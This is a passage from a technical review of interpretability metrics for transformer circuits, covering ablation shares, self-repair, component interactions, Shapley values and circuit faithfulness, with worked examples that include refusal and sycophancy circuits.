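| Share of the clean score | 1.5 / 4.0 | 37.5% | Components or models, if a score of zero means that the behaviour is absent |
| Share of the clean-to-corrupted gap | 1.5 / 6.0 | 25% | Components or models, on the same prompt pairs |
| Standardised by the spread of effects | 1.5 / 1.27 | 1.18 | How consistent different components' effects are across prompts |
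| Standardised by the spread of clean scores | 1.5 / 3.0 | 0.5 | Effects relative to the ordinary variation between prompts |

Shares are most useful for comparing models. A loss of 1.5 logits means less in a model whose logit differences average 20 than in one where they average 4. But a share doesn't show the size of the gap it is taken from, so 25 per cent of a gap of 6.0 looks the same as 25 per cent of a gap of 0.06.

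Barez and colleagues give formulas for two such shares. Their necessity score is the fraction of the model's performance that is lost when component $S$ takes the reference value $r$:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[m(x; S \leftarrow r)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[m(x)\big]}$$

For head A this is 1 − 2.5/4.0, or 0.375. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) divides the same kind of loss by the gap between clean and corrupted runs, which would give head A 0.25. Its corrupted run for refusal is unusual in that it keeps the harmful prompt and deletes the refusal direction throughout the model. A loss of 100 per cent therefore means that the output falls to its level in that edited model.

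The necessity score works only if zero means no behaviour, which is a reasonable assumption for a logit difference but not for every measure. If removing a component cuts accuracy on a two-way choice from 100 per cent to 50, the model has dropped to chance, but the score is only 0.5. Log probabilities are never positive, so with them the score even has the wrong sign. In the first intervention above, the log probability falls from −0.018 to −0.079, which gives a necessity score of about −3.3 although the component was helping.

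The other share, counterfactual effect recovery, concerns restoration. Let $x_1$ be a corrupted prompt, $x_2$ a clean one and $h_S(x_2)$ the component's activation on the clean prompt. Then

$$\text{Recovery} = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\left[\frac{m\big(x_1; S \leftarrow h_S(x_2)\big) - m(x_1)}{m(x_2) - m(x_1)}\right]$$

Putting head A back raised the corrupted average by 0.6, a 0.10 share of the 6.0 gap. However, the formula calculates a share for each pair of prompts and then averages the shares. The result can differ greatly from the average effect divided by the average gap. For example, if a patch adds 0.6 on each of two pairs whose gaps are 6.0 and 0.2, the shares are 0.1 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.55. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.19.

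### Shares above 100 per cent, below zero and close to infinity

Real circuits can produce shares far above or below 1, the value that would match the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. As more features were included, the scores moved slowly towards 1, but sometimes moved away from it.

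A circuit can score above 100 per cent because it leaves out components that normally work against the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same omission can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and call this an unsolved problem. For example, if the gap of 6.0 consists of 9.0 from helpful heads and −3.0 from harmful ones, a circuit with two-thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also scores 6.0, or 100 per cent.

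The most extreme values come from small denominators. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found a separate circuit for each sentence. They measured unfaithfulness, the absolute distance between a circuit's share and 1. For one sentence it was 0.267 with 31 connections, then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Extreme values usually occurred on sentences whose clean and corrupted scores were nearly equal, which made the denominator small. The raw difference between the circuit's score and the model's tended to be smaller on those sentences than on others.

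Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that when the model responds weakly to a sentence, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute about the same. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total. They conclude that unfaithfulness can be used to track how one circuit improves as it grows, but not to rank circuits for different sentences.

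One remedy is to report shares with their signs, but treat a share as invalid if the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is close to zero or has the wrong sign, meaning that the corrupted prompt scored higher than the clean one. The CircuitKIT software does this, as described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). It keeps other negative shares because they show that the circuit did worse than the corrupted baseline. Researchers who apply such a rule prompt by prompt should also report how many prompts it excluded, because the remaining ones are a different set of inputs.

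Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a bounded metric instead. With $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{corrupted}}$ for the full model's scores and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ for the circuit's score on the clean prompt, it is

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. It is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and it penalises overshoot as much as undershoot. They illustrate it with three multiple-choice questions about marketing, scored by the right option's probability minus the average of the three wrong ones:

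| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Ordinary share | NDF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The bounded metric, NDF, is much steadier than the ordinary share, which Wu and Barez found fluctuated widely with circuit size on 152 astronomy questions, even after averaging. But NDF is steadier because it discards information. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score zero, although one missed the model's score by 0.14 and the other by 1.09. Question 2 scores 0.68 even though its corrupted version favoured the right answer more than the original did, so the pair had failed to isolate the behaviour. CircuitKIT's rule would reject that pair. Random circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on the harder question sets, so a score of zero is not the level of chance.

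Whether a metric should penalise overshoot depends on whether the goal is to perform the task well or to match the full model. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark from which Wu and Barez derive their metric, treats these goals as separate and equally valid. A circuit with a share of 1.32 more than meets the first goal but partly fails the second. KL divergence avoids overshoot because no circuit can be closer to the model than a perfect match. *MechRL* (2026) rescales the divergence so that a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

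### Raw or standardised units

Dividing head A's effect by the standard deviation of its effects across prompts gives 1.18, which measures how consistent the effect is. By this method, a head that adds exactly 0.01 logits on every prompt has an infinite standardised effect, because the standard deviation is zero, even though the head hardly matters. Dividing by the standard deviation of the clean scores avoids this problem and gives 0.5 for head A, but the result depends on how varied the prompts are. If the prompts were more uniform and their clean scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 3.0, the same 1.5-logit effect would be 1.5 standard deviations.

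Standardising doesn't remove the effect of the output measure either. Wu and Barez took 50 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, such as a preference for "he" after "The doctor said that". They found a circuit for each sentence, deleted its gender-related SAE features and measured how far the bias fell. They then compared the 27 sentences whose circuits had an NDF above 0.8 with the other 23:

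| Scale | Fall in bias, NDF above 0.8 | Fall in bias, other sentences | Cohen's *d* between the groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logits | 0.912 | 0.320 | 0.977 |
| Probability | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.439 |

By Cohen's labels, the difference between the groups is large when measured in logits but below medium when measured in probability, even though the interventions were the same. The first group started with slightly more bias in logits (3.435 against 3.090), but this explains little of the difference, because bias fell by about 27 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second.

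Standardised effects are still useful for arbitrary units, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10 or the activation of an SAE feature. Logits are not arbitrary, because a fall of 1.5 divides the ratio of two probabilities by the same factor whatever the prompts. For logits, it is better to report the raw effect with the clean score, the corrupted score and both standard deviations. A reader can calculate every figure in the table of scales from those numbers, but can't recover the raw effect from a *d* of 0.5 alone.

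### Whether "small" and "large" can mean anything

Cohen's labels drew on behavioural research, but nobody has a comparable record of typical effects inside networks. Interpretability researchers have started to adopt their own cut-offs. Following earlier work, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 per cent of the gap between clean and corrupted runs.

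Recovering 85 per cent of a gap means different things under different output measures. In the invented model, the gap in logit difference runs from −2.0 to 4.0, so recovering 85 per cent of it requires a logit difference of 3.1. In probability, the same gap runs from 0.119 to 0.982, and recovering 85 per cent requires a logit difference of only about 1.76, which recovers 63 per cent of the gap in logits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scores one of its tasks in logits and another in probability. It reports the circuit size needed to reach several targets, so readers can at least see how much a conclusion depends on the cut-off.

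Barez and colleagues define a component's coverage as the fraction of prompts on which its absolute effect is at least a threshold $\tau$. Head A's coverage is 80 per cent if $\tau$ is 0.5 logits, 60 per cent if it is 1 and 40 per cent if it is 2. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis and need calibrating against data.

One way to scale a circuit's score is to compare it with the scores of random circuits of the same size. CircuitKIT subtracts the random circuits' average score, then divides by their standard deviation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 100 random sets of connections, and all 75 of its circuits beat every random set. This shows that not just any set of connections of that size would have done as well, but the test is easy to pass. If most random sets do almost nothing, their scores hardly vary,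 and even a weak circuit will be many standard deviations above them.

A threshold for calling an effect "large" is clearer when it marks a practical consequence. On a prompt where the right name leads by 4.0 logits, an effect must exceed 4.0 to reverse the model's preference, so an effect of 1.5 leaves it unchanged. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the corresponding threshold would be the largest rise in harmful responses that its developer would accept. Neither threshold carries over to other tasks.

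## Components that overlap, compensate or depend on each other

If components acted independently, the effects of removing each one would add up to the effect of removing them all. But one component can perform another's function, cancel its output or depend on it, and then the sum can be much smaller or larger than the effect of removing them together.

### OR and AND arrangements

Suppose components A and B both feed a third component that produces a behaviour, and neither A nor B affects the other. The output measure is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In an OR arrangement, either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, while an AND arrangement requires both. For comparison, the last column shows two independent components that each add 0.5 to the output measure.

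| | OR | AND | Independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output with neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of each | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restoration effect of each | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the removal effects | 0% | 200% | 100% |

In the OR arrangement, removing A changes nothing because B still produces the behaviour, while restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back completely. In the AND arrangement, removing A destroys the behaviour, and restoring A alone does not bring it back. The removal effects of A and B therefore add up to 0 per cent of the behaviour in the OR arrangement and 200 per cent in the AND arrangement, although A and B together produce all of it in both cases.

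Heimersheim and Nanda point out that searching by removal finds both components of an AND arrangement, and searching by restoration finds both components of an OR arrangement. In real transformers, they expect AND arrangements where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements where heads work in parallel as backups.

The interaction between A and B has a size of its own. Write $v(AB)$ for the output when both have their clean activations, $v(A)$ when only A does, and $v(\varnothing)$ when neither does. The interaction term is

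$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction term is −1 for the OR arrangement, +1 for the AND arrangement and 0 for independent components. It equals A's removal effect minus A's restoration effect, which was 0.9 for head A in the invented two-name model.

To measure the interaction between two components, a researcher has to remove both together. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test. But testing pairs is not enough, because if three heads are interchangeable, removing any two of them still has no effect. There are $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible sets of heads, so researchers need a reason to choose which sets to test. Wang and colleagues grouped heads by the job they seemed to do. To check that a head in their circuit mattered, they first removed other heads, usually the rest of its group, and then measured the effect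 of removing that head too. Every head mattered by this test, although removing some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In that circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once and found that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started to write the right name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name. Compensation by later components is called self-repair.

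McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they replaced the output of the attention or MLP block with its output on other prompts. They then compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is what the block's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token.
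- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the block's output and let later layers respond. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, call this the indirect effect.

For most prompts and layers, removing a block lowered the logit of the preferred token by less than the block's direct effect. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a block also removes any help it gave to later layers. It was smaller partly because a later attention block often increased its contribution, which is called the Hydra effect. Replacing the attention output of layer 18, for example, made layer 20 contribute more. In addition, some late MLPs had been lowering the preferred token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention block that raised it was gone.

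These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, an attention block that directly adds 2.0 logits would have a total effect of only about 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 70 per cent as the amount by which backups compensate, and they find it reassuring that the remaining 30 per cent is usually large enough to notice. But the figure comes from removing whole attention blocks in one model on factual prompts, and it includes the MLPs' weaker opposition as well as the backup attention.

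The 70 per cent figure also doesn't transfer to single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the head's direct effect minus the drop in the final logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda reject any uniform rule such as 70 per cent, and researchers can't recover a head's direct effect by dividing its removal effect by 0.3.

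### What causes self-repair

Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They say this disproves Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout causes self-repair, but dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head that helps to predict the right token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the factors before and after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct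 effect, then, with no other component responding,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head gives a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

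The reference value affects how often this happens. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent when the head's output was replaced with a value from other text, 99 per cent with its mean and 100 per cent with zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, with each token's share limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. They treat this figure as a rough sign that the mechanism matters. They suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, because this form of repair is a side effect of the intervention and is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

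The weakening of the late MLPs' opposition is a different mechanism. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.7, but no component has taken over the first one's role. The later component was already cancelling most of the first one's contribution in the intact model. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by comparing the later component's direct effect before and after the removal. A backup's direct effect grows from a low level, while that of a cancelling component starts negative and moves towards zero.

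Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of this cancelling. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. These neurons vary by prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the strongest self-repair.

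Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation for backup heads. Each layer may refine a draft of the prediction by reducing whatever error remains. On this account, later heads do not repeat a task that an earlier head has finished, but if a researcher removes the earlier head, a later one can perform the task instead. Consistent with this, the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even when no head has been removed. They also start doing so on the name movers' task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, Rushing and Nanda have the impression that induction heads are not repaired, so the explanation may apply only to some tasks.

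### Components that act against the behaviour

Some components consistently work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name mover" heads, which attend to the right name, as the name mover heads do, but lower its logit. Removing their contribution raised the logit difference. They speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, because its training heavily penalised confident mistakes. If so, a head can have a negative effect on this task and still improve the model's predictions overall.

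Components can also routinely oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart tended to be unrelated or to reinforce each other.

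Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer's output causes the next layer's opposition by changing how much of that output the next layer received. Doubling it strengthened the opposition, and removing it made the next layer add to the missing direction, especially in the early layers. They warn that such large changes put the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that the response to removal may have a separate cause. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and some other families, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-2's backup heads. In the families that do show it, measuring what a layer adds to the residual stream can overstate how much survives to affect the output.

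A component can also appear to oppose a behaviour because of how the behaviour is measured. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to predict later text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. For most heads other than induction heads, removing the head appeared to improve in-context learning. The suggested explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute. For example, if removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.7 at the 500th, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 although both predictions got worse.

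### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In-context learning also shows how overlap between two groups of heads can mislead researchers. In another common sense, the term means picking up a task from a few examples, such as a list of words paired with their opposites. Researchers had credited this ability to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Later work pointed to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding those outputs to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

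Yin and Steinhardt compared the two groups in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving every head two scores (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). The induction score measures how much attention the head pays, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. The function-vector score is a restoration effect. To measure it, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's activation with its average from correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

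Only a few heads were in the top 2 per cent on both the induction and function-vector scores, and seven of the models had none. The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the damage approached that from removing function-vector heads, but the two sets also overlapped more. They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing any induction head that was also in the top 2 per cent for function vectors. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing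 random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. They conclude that most of the induction heads' apparent effect had come from heads with both properties.

This second experiment measures what induction heads add while the strongest function-vector heads are still working. Even if their effect is near that of random heads, induction heads could still contribute, because an OR arrangement would produce the same result. The reverse experiment shows that the top induction heads cannot fully replace the function-vector heads. The comparison may slightly favour function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on similar tasks but chose induction heads by their attention patterns. To limit this advantage, they tested the heads on tasks they had not used for selection.

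The result also depends on model size and on the output measure. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. They attribute earlier studies' different conclusion mainly to this difference in measures.

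### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value assigns each component a single number, and the numbers always add up to the joint effect. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Applied to a network, the method starts with every component at its reference value and switches them on one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the change in output when that component is switched on, averaged over all possible orders.

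Two components can be added in two orders. In the OR arrangement, whichever component comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. A therefore gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. In the AND arrangement, the second component raises the output, and the average is again 0.5. For two components, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and restoration effects. Head A gets (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 of the 6.0 gap, and the rest of the model gets 4.95.

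For a set $N$ of $n$ components, let $v(T)$ be the output when the components in $T$ compute as usual and all others take their reference values. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding $i$ to the set $T$. The fraction before it is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

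- The values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Interchangeable components get equal values.
- A component that never changes the output gets zero.
- If an output measure is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of components. That takes about a million runs per prompt for 20 components and is impossible for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers sample random orders of the components instead, but a thousand orders of 144 heads would still take about 143,000 runs per prompt.

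Neuroscientists have used Shapley values because damage to one brain region can have little effect if another region compensates. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) calculated them from experiments that disabled several parts of a network together. They tested the method on a neurophysiological model and on data from temporarily deactivated brain regions. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to filters, the units that detect visual patterns in image classifiers. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values was enough to destroy the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network.

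*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2023) calculated Shapley values for attention heads in multilingual language models to find heads that interfered with a particular language. Removing those heads improved performance in that language. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2025) calculated Shapley values for heads in BERT and RoBERTa on a range of grammatical phenomena, and found that related phenomena tended to rely on similar groups of heads.

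These uses show that Shapley values can help to select components, but the values depend on a convention for dividing credit as well as on the network's behaviour. The Banzhaf value, an alternative, gives equal weight to every set of other components. If three interchangeable components are in an OR arrangement, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values add up to only three-quarters of the behaviour, so Shapley values are better suited to dividing a total into shares.

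Shapley values also depend on how the researcher divides up the network, so A's value can change even though its role does not. In the OR arrangement, A gets 1/2. If the researcher splits B into two parts that are both needed for B to work, A gets 2/3 and each part of B gets 1/6. If either part is enough on its own, A gets 1/3.

Self-repair causes another problem. Suppose A alone produces the behaviour in the intact model and B is active only when A is missing. This gives the same four outputs as any other OR arrangement, so A and B each get 0.5. Equal scores are reasonable for deciding which components to protect from damage, but misleading as a description of what the intact model does. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether an output should be attributed to the component that normally produces it or to those that would compensate for its loss.

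With many components, the Shapley value also depends little on a component's effect in the intact model. The formula gives the same total weight to each size of set, so the effect of removing one head from an otherwise intact GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, gets only 1/144 of the weight. Half of the weight goes to runs in which more than half of the other heads are missing, and the model may behave very differently in those runs.

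### Whether interacting causes have shares

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, their effect can't be divided into a share for each. If two people build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. He thought it equally senseless to divide a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

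Lewontin also objected to replacing these shares with shares of variance, because variance shares depend on which genes and environments are common in the population studied. Average removal effects depend in the same way on which prompts are common. In an OR arrangement where B is always active, removing B changes the output only on prompts where A is inactive. B's average removal effect is therefore 0.1 if A is active on 90 per cent of prompts and 0.9 if A is active on 10 per cent, although the mechanism is identical.

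Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, the full table of outcomes for every combination of genes and environment. Nobody can complete that table for human beings, but a researcher can easily complete one for a few components of a network by running the same prompt with every combination of them removed or intact. The table then shows the exact effect of removing or restoring any of those components, for that prompt and the chosen reference values.

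But Lewontin's main objection to shares holds even when researchers have the full table. The OR and AND tables at the start of this section are complete, yet nothing in either makes A responsible for exactly half of the behaviour. The Shapley value assigns A half in both cases by adding the rule that interacting components should split the credit evenly. The objection doesn't apply to the effects of specified interventions, and shares can still be approximately right when interactions are small. In Vig and colleagues' experiments on gender bias, the attention heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, so dividing that effect among heads was a reasonable approximation. The neurons' separate effects fell far short of their joint effect, so percentages for individual neurons would have depended far more on the choice of rule than on anything measured in the model.

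## Measuring a whole circuit

Researchers can avoid dividing credit between interacting components by measuring the whole set at once. They leave a circuit intact, replace everything outside it and report how much of the model's behaviour remains. A result of 90 per cent does not always mean that the circuit explains 90 per cent of the behaviour, and several further tests show when it does not.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

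Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by three criteria. Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, and $m(C)$ is the average when only circuit $C$ computes as usual. $M \setminus K$ and $C \setminus K$ are the model and the circuit after the researcher also replaces a set of components $K$.

- Faithfulness requires $|m(M) - m(C)|$ to be small, so the circuit alone should behave like the model.
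- Completeness requires $|m(M \setminus K) - m(C \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ inside the circuit, so the two should also respond alike to damage.
- Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For some set $K$, replacing $v$ as well as $K$ should change the circuit's score noticeably.

Suppose components A and B form an OR arrangement and a researcher reports a circuit containing only A. The circuit is faithful, because A alone produces the behaviour. But if the researcher replaces A in both the full model and the circuit, the model still produces the behaviour through B and the circuit does not, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B fixes this, and B also passes the minimality test, because it matters once A is gone.

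The circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent, reported earlier, means it falls about 0.46 logits short of the full model. Completeness was harder to establish, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two behaved similarly. But a search for the worst subsets found some where they differed widely. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit but failed the completeness test. The 87 per cent therefore describes the circuit only with all its heads in place, and a circuit with a similar score can be a poor predictor of what happens when heads are removed.

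### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A simpler check is to run the experiment both ways, once keeping only the circuit and once removing only the circuit. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports both results as shares of the gap between clean and corrupted runs:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C\text{ only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(C\text{ removed})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

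$F$ is the circuit's restoration effect and $N$ its removal effect, each divided by the gap. In the OR arrangement, a circuit containing only A has an $F$ of 100 per cent and an $N$ of 0. In the AND arrangement, the values are reversed. A high $F$ with a low $N$ means that the circuit can produce the behaviour, but so can the rest of the model. If $N$ is high and $F$ is low, the behaviour depends on both the circuit and something outside it.

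Removing the circuit is the same run as keeping only the rest of the model, so the rest has an $F$ of $1 - N(C)$. If $F$ measured separate shares of the behaviour, the circuit's $F$ and the rest's would add up to 100 per cent. They don't always do so for three circuits that the study found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model (all figures are percentages):

| What the circuit does | Connections | $F$ | $N$ | Rest alone | Circuit alone plus rest alone |
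|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Produces the refusal direction | 699 | 98.8 | 93.9 | 6.1 | 104.9 |
| Passes on the effect of steering against refusal | 8,000 | 87.1 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 87.4 |
| Produces a direction for sycophancy, or flattery | 3,403 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 122.5 |

For the first circuit, "nearly all" is a fair summary by either measure. For the second, about 13 per cent of the effect appears only when the circuit and the rest of the model work together. The third can restore 82 per cent of the gap, but removing it loses only 59.5 per cent, because the rest of the model can restore 40.5 per cent alone. Treating the third circuit and the rest of the model as two players gives the circuit a Shapley value of about 71 per cent, halfway between 82 and 59.5. None of these three numbers is the single correct share that the circuit explains, so a report should give both $F$ and $N$.

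The share also depends on whether the output measure is a logit difference or the behaviour itself. The same study compared two refusal circuits, each with 10,699 connections. One came from a single search, and the other combined separate searches before and after layer 15. Measured in logits, they recovered 71.1 and 85.6 per cent of the gap. The study also had the model write full responses to 64 harmful prompts. The intact model refused 98.4 per cent of them, compared with 31.3 per cent in the corrupted condition. It refused 51.6 per cent when only the first circuit worked normally and 90.6 per cent when only the second did. Those are about 30 and 88 per cent of the gap in refusal rates, so the logit measure greatly overstated how much of the refusal behaviour the first circuit recovered.

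### Scoring circuits of every size

A circuit usually comes from a ranking of connections and a decision about how many to keep. *MIB*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, scores the ranking at many sizes so that this decision does not affect comparisons between methods. For a circuit $C_k$ that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's connections, faithfulness is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

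Here $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced, and $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right on the altered prompt. The benchmark computes $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, joins the points with straight lines, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

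CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.3 at every size up to half the connections, then fall steadily to 1 as the rest are added. Its CPR is 1.225, which is better than a perfect match's 1, but its CMD is 0.225, which is worse than a perfect match's 0.

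Methods also differ in whether they select connections, whole components or single dimensions of a component's output. To compare them, the benchmark uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum is over the circuit's connections. $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in component $u$'s output, and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions that the circuit includes. A whole component adds as much to the sum as all its outgoing connections. If a component has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes a quarter of its dimensions, it adds 25.

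Both integrals give every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so circuits with more than a tenth of the connections determine about 90 per cent of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1 per cent but matched the model perfectly from 2 per cent upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, close to the best scores on the benchmark. A method that recovered nothing until it included every connection would score about 0.75. The benchmark's random rankings score 0.68 to 0.75, so random circuits recover very little even with half the model's connections.

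A good CPR or CMD is therefore evidence about a method, and it does not imply that any particular small circuit explains the behaviour.

### The leading methods

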